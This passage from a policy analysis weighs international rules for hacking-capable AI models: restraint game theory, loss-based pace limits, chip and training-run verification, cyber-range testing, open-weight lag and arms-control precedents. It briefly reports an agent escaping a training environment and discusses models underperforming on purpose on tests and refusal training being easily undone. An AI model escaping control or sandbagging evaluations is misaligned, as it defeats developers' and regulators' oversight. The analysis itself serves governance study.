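In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more than holding back whatever the other side does, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3. The last row describes a country that might lose control of its own model or provoke an attack by getting too far ahead. It prefers to hold back only if it expects the other side to do the same. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half.

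Wagman likewise argues that restraint requires "sufficient confidence that the other is also constrained". This is why the two parts of Martin and Kelly's model depend on each other. Audits and reports could give each country the confidence that makes restraint rational.

Two countries can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each values the next round at δ times the present one, and both know that one act of cheating will end cooperation for good. Holding back is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). With these numbers, holding back is worth at least as much as cheating if δ is at least one third.

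An agreement about cyber-capable models may be easier to keep than one about superintelligence. Leads in hacking can be short, as Mythos Preview's was, so a party that cheats could face retaliation once its rivals catch up. A lead in AI that builds better AI might be permanent, and if so, a party that cheated to get it would have no retaliation to fear.

### Limits on capability or pace

In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments that the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated as a proposal to slow down. Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", and he and Altman promised access for outside evaluators. That month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. The companies then signed the White House accord,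 in which Altman says they agreed to develop safety standards.

These commitments did not set a speed or a stopping point. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures show whether development is getting faster, but someone still has to decide what pace is too fast.

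In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

#### How perplexity works

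Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Taking the logarithm of each probability, averaging over all the tokens and reversing the sign gives the log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Researchers usually call this quantity "loss". They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

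On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with the arrival of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects another jump between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what the new abilities will be.

That point may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the score had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76, the score of a model that produced major mathematical results, to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

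Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the approach on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

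#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied by publishing his company's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit, including that loss ignores reinforcement learning done after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compared loss with an index that combines many tests of ability.

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
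|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of text but scored 12 points below o3 on the index. Three of Anthropic's models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity although almost three years separated them. A limit based on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

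Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the score by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. Even honest companies would struggle to compare results. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token. Suppose a passage is equally hard for two models, with a total of 120 on the logarithmic scale for each. A model that splits it into 130 tokens scores 0.92, and one that splits it into 180 scores 0.67. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but companies would also need a common set of test texts and a way to keep it out of their training data.

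The third objection is the most serious for cyber-capable models. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning is also well suited to teaching hacking, because a computer can automatically check whether an attack worked. A loss limit might therefore block a harmless model that predicts text very well while allowing a smaller one trained intensively in hacking.

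One advantage of perplexity is that a developer can measure it during pretraining, whereas a cyber range can test a model only once it is able to act. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for many possible limits, and one of her colleagues considered it much better than compute because it reflects improvements in efficiency. Kaplan also values it for forecasting a model's strength. He would combine several measures, including overall ability, skill at evading monitors and how far AI speeds up AI research. For hacking, a sensible combination would use perplexity as an early warning and a cyber test to decide whether a limit applies.

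Even a perfect measure would not settle who should choose the limit. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a global citizens' assembly, independent of the companies and national governments, set the pace. An assembly would have more legitimacy than a few chief executives, but it would still need a government to enforce its decisions. Companies may also need a government's approval to slow down together, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break competition law.

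### Putting a rule into law

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that, given the companies' own warnings, work on international law to regulate AI is urgent. Harold Koh is the State Department's former chief lawyer. Their approach differs from Altman and Brockman's because a legal duty would bind governments even if a company's leaders changed their minds.

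International rules could take the form of a framework convention, in which countries first agree on general aims and procedures and add detailed protocols later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for such a convention. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. The 1985 Vienna Convention contained few firm duties, but two years later the Montreal Protocol required cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For cyber-capable models, a convention could begin with incident reports and leave release restrictions for a later protocol.

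Some lawyers doubt that a treaty is the right tool. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes whether international governance is desirable from whether international law should provide it. Treaties are slow to negotiate and amend, while hacking tests can become obsolete in months. Aviation partly avoids this problem because ICAO's council can change technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and the changes take effect unless a majority of member countries object. A treaty could put a cyber threshold in an annex that is amended the same way, so countries would not have to ratify a new treaty each time testers built a harder hacking test.

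### Combinations and conflicts

Common tests are useful with every other option. A catch-up period needs a test to determine when it starts, export licensing needs a way to decide which weights are dangerous, and an agency needs a shared method to compare countries. For red lines on behaviour, the same institutes could look for forbidden actions while measuring skill. Incident reports are also useful whatever else governments decide.

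Non-proliferation conflicts most with the other proposals. Controls aimed at China make it harder to reach a bargain with China, and a list of trusted countries discourages other countries from joining an agency. Non-proliferation would be easier to reconcile with wider access if governments controlled the weights strictly but let vetted defenders everywhere use the models through the developer's servers. The developer could still cut off a user who attacked somebody else. Its government could also cut off access, so countries worried about another shutdown like June's might still prefer open weights.

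Limits on the pace of AI development would give defenders more time to repair software if every leading developer stopped at the same limit. But if only American companies stopped, Chinese companies could catch up, as U.S. officials fear. Open-weight models would continue to spread in either case.

A deal between two countries can leave room for a global one. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments negotiated changes before it opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons won stronger promises about peaceful technology and disarmament. Washington and Beijing could likewise start by proposing a catch-up period, but other countries would have good reason to ask for access to defensive models before accepting it.

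## Could international rules be verified and enforced?

Most of the proposed rules ask a government to restrain its own companies on the promise that rivals will restrain theirs. Few governments would do so for long without a way to check that the others were complying. How hard that would be depends on the exact rule. The example used here is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that no company may release a model that scores above a certain level on a cyber range until an international body has approved its safeguards.

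A limit on releasing models is easier to check than a limit on training them, because a company can't sell a model or publish its weights without people noticing. But a developer that trained a dangerous model in secret and never released it would not break the rule.

### Declaring the training run

The developer first tells the international body that it is about to train a large model, which gives the testers time to prepare. Since a developer might stay silent, the body also needs ways to find undeclared training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips, and finding unreported older chips.

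Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Older chips are much harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but the buildings it has identified hold only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a determined government could find more. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists methods that need nobody's permission, including satellite images, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

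Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden site of that size could train a model that takes 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days. If algorithms became six times more efficient over the next year, an equally capable model would take about seven weeks. For this reason Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends tracking chips, because rogue data centres would be difficult to detect.

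At known sites, some methods are ready and others barely exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 of them, including these four:

| Method | What it shows | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | Misses developers that own their chips |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Whether a cluster is training a model | Usable now with a cooperative cloud company | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
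| Electricity monitoring | That a large computing site exists and is busy | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI from, say, climate simulation |
| Counters inside the chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development | No working prototypes |

Ansari found that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread. By that estimate, even if work started today, the mechanisms would not be in wide use for five and a half to eight years.

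Simpler methods could provide some verification sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power meters in declared data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video tours directed by an outside auditor as relatively established but relatively invasive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic.

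*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, still concluded that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. A developer might avoid detection by understating the size of a training run or splitting it between several companies' data centres. This matters less for a rule about release, because the developer would still have to pass the test before selling the model.

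### Testing the model

Suppose the limit is one completed attack in ten attempts on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten attempts and appearing to be below the limit. Over thirty attempts, the chance of failing every one falls to about 4%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports a cost of about $85 per attempt for Claude Opus 4.6, so testers could afford thirty attempts, at around $2,550 in total.

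Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem. A developer could train its model to do badly on anything that looks like the range, or give the testers poor tools to run it with. Testers can try to bring out hidden ability with better tools and extra training, but this requires deep access, and they may not know when to stop looking. MIRI, which favours an international halt to superintelligence, says in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

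The two countries would also have to agree on a range. If they had chosen Zero Energy, AISI's hardest, the rule would have stopped both of OpenAI's Astra models but not Claude Mythos 5, which the American government restricted in June. Any change to the range would affect whose models the rule stopped, so the countries would have to negotiate again to update it.

During a test, the developer would want to keep its weights secret, and the testers would want to keep their range secret, since a developer that had seen it could train a model to beat it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using security features built into AI chips, so that the hardware certifies which model ran and how it scored. The scheme could fail if an operator mixed compliant chips with others that did not log what they sent. Running a whole simulated network this way would probably also be harder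 than running a written exam.

The alternative is to give outsiders direct access. OpenAI gives AISI versions of its models with the safeguards switched off, but it is very unlikely to do the same for Chinese officials. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of labs by governments while building international institutions more slowly. Each country could test its own companies' models, but each would then need a reason to believe the other's results.

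### Matching the released model to the tested one

After the test, the international body could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from them. Changing a single weight produces a different string. The technique is decades old and works very well for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and compare their fingerprint with the approved one.

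Customers of a closed model receive only its answers, so they can't compute the fingerprint, and a developer could have one version tested and sell another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. That processor could sign statements about what the chip was running, and breaking the seal would erase the processor's signing key. Until such hardware exists, the body would have to send inspectors to the developer's data centres, or buy access like any customer and check that the answers are consistent with the tested model.

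A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't show which safeguards are in place, because these are often separate programs. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, could have shared one fingerprint despite their different filters. The body would need to approve the filters too, and developers change those often. In June, Anthropic trained a new one in less than three weeks.

### Changes after release

If every small update to a model already on sale needed approval, the body would delay security fixes, but if it exempted small updates, a developer could add hacking skill through a series of them. A model can also become more dangerous even if its weights don't change, because people write better software around it. Approval would therefore have to expire, and the body would need enough staff to retest old models.

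Once a model's weights are released openly, there is nothing left to monitor. AISI points out that users can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

An honest body could therefore hardly approve the safeguards of any open-weight model above the limit, so the rule would in practice ban publishing such a model's weights. Most of the burden would fall on China, because its leading developers publish their weights while the leading American ones sell access. The Chinese government might reasonably see a neutral-sounding rule as protection for OpenAI and Anthropic.

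### Responding to a breach

A government can have a closed model switched off within hours, as the June export-control order showed. If a developer refuses, inspectors who control a data centre could cut its power, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort. Nobody can recall published weights, so a penalty could only discourage the next developer.

That may be enough for companies. If a company expects to gain *G* by releasing a model without approval, and faces a penalty *F* with probability *p*, it is better off complying when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. An open-weight release is public, so *p* is close to 1 and the penalty only has to exceed the gain. If a company secretly runs a closed model that differs from the approved one, *p* might be 0.2, and the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain.

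Governments are harder to punish. If Washington allowed an unapproved model to go ahead, Beijing could complain, retaliate in trade or leave the agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise says that its methods can detect a violation but can't enforce compliance.

### States that want the capability

The imagined rule does not cover what a government does with a model that nobody has released. An intelligence agency could use such a model to find flaws in foreign systems and keep them secret, and its government would still be complying fully. The rule might help the agency, since fewer defenders would have a model that could find the same flaws.

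The testers may also have close ties to intelligence agencies. Britain's NCSC, which helped review the design of Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence service. This connection gives AISI access to people who understand real attacks, but a Chinese developer would be wary of giving AISI an unreleased model. American companies would have the same worry about a Chinese institute.

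Weights are also easier to steal than a missile. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A rule about when developers may release a model would not cover a spy who copied an American one, and the owner might never find out. The agreement would need a separate duty to protect the weights, which would commit governments that spy on each other's AI companies to helping prevent that spying.

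### How far open-weight models trail

How long restrictions on closed models can keep a capability scarce depends largely on how soon an open-weight model matches it. The clearest official evidence concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. Four days before that deadline, the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on the model's hacking skills.

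They ran two tests. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It measures how far the model gets towards a complete exploit, from crashing the program to taking control of it. The second was ten attempts at The Last Ones.

| | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
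|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to the most severe level | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The rule would have kept its weights private if the limit had been one success in ten. The result arrived in time, but neither institute had any power over Moonshot.

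The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off. The versions on public sale refuse much of this work, so a criminal would have found a smaller difference between them and Kimi K3.

Other researchers have tried to express the gap as a length of time. AISI matched open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) made a similar comparison for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, using an index of cyber tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general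 scores.

| Open-weight model | Ability | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models released from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | Overall | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported in July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, reported in October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured in December 2026 | General | 93 days |

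The newest evidence on hacking concerns the same model as the last row. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, had caught up with Mythos 5, the American model from June. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small company network called Doing Life, the Chinese model completed three in ten attacks and Mythos 5 completed two in ten. Each successful attack cost about $42. There were no human defenders, and neither model could complete Zero Energy.

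Holding back a leading model therefore probably delays free public access to its level of hacking ability by four to seven months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and weights at least roughly as capable were public about seven months later. If GPT-6.2 Astra follows the same pattern, an open-weight equivalent would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC similarly thinks open-weight models are likely to match today's best closed models in 2027.

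An agreement to keep the leading models off the market could change this gap and might slow rivals that rely on distillation. If China enforced the rule against Moonshot and Z.ai, the capability would stay scarce until someone outside the agreement caught up. If only American companies held back, the gap would shrink.

### What the delay is worth

One objection is that the effort would be pointless if it achieved only a few months' delay. Governments would build an inspection system, offend their own companies and deny useful tools to hospitals and banks, yet anyone could download the same capability by the summer. Defenders would also make little progress in that time. At the pace of Anthropic's recorded fixes this autumn, they would fix only about 50 of its nearly 38,000 findings in seven months.

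Attackers don't need the strongest models to exploit slow patching. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

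Supporters of delay reply that it gives defenders time to patch, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time. How much the delay helps depends on how fast defenders act. A four-month delay is about six times as long as the 19-day wait for a typical Firefox fix. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service typically offers a patch to 90% of an organisation's computers within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. But a factory controller or a medical device may have to wait more than four months for a maintenance window.

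The delay also does little good unless defenders can use the restricted model while attackers can't. AISI defines preparation time on the assumption that defenders have access to the most capable closed systems. A rule that kept a model from everyone would postpone attacks without helping defenders find the flaws. Approval should therefore come in stages, first for software makers and later for the public, much as Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview.

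Open models also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face in July. Its chief executive says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* called this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are sound, and they suggest publishing such models somewhat later, after the makers of common software have had a chance to use them.

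Events in October gave each side some support. Researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expected the number of discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time, but thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working". If flaws are being found and fixed faster than programmers create new ones, each month of delay leaves attackers fewer to exploit. If the backlog keeps growing, delay mainly helps people whose software makers patch quickly, though there are a great many of them.

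### What arms control managed without certainty

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. The 1963 nuclear test ban suggests that an agreement can still help if it leaves out activities that are hard to verify. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty did not end the arms race, but it sharply reduced radioactive fallout. A rule about releasing AI systems would similarly cover what outsiders can see but not secret development.

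A later limit on underground tests shows how countries can live with an uncertain measurement. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons, and each estimated the size of the other's explosions from earthquake waves. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought American officials were misreading the waves, which travelled differently through the rock under the Soviet site. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site to improve its estimates, and the treaty took effect in 1990. American and Chinese AI testers could compare methods more cheaply by running Kimi K3 through the same range, because both can download the model and neither would reveal a secret.

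Enemies can inspect each other closely when the object being inspected is large enough. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how, under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors could watch the gates of a chip factory in much the same way, but a model's weights could be carried out on a hard drive that fits in a pocket. Detection also did not save the treaty, from which the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

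Biological weapons are a closer comparison for a capability that a state can hide in ordinary laboratories. The 1972 convention banned them but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union joined while running a vast secret program that lasted until the early 1990s. An agreement to stop intelligence agencies from using cyber-capable models would probably fare no better.

American officials judged the 1987 missile treaty by whether they could detect serious cheating early enough to respond. Inspectors could miss a few hidden missiles because those would not have changed the balance of power. The imagined rule could meet that standard for closed models, because governments could still switch off a model that inspectors caught late. It could not meet the standard for open weights, because although everyone would see the breach on the first day, thousands of people could already have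 their own copies by then.
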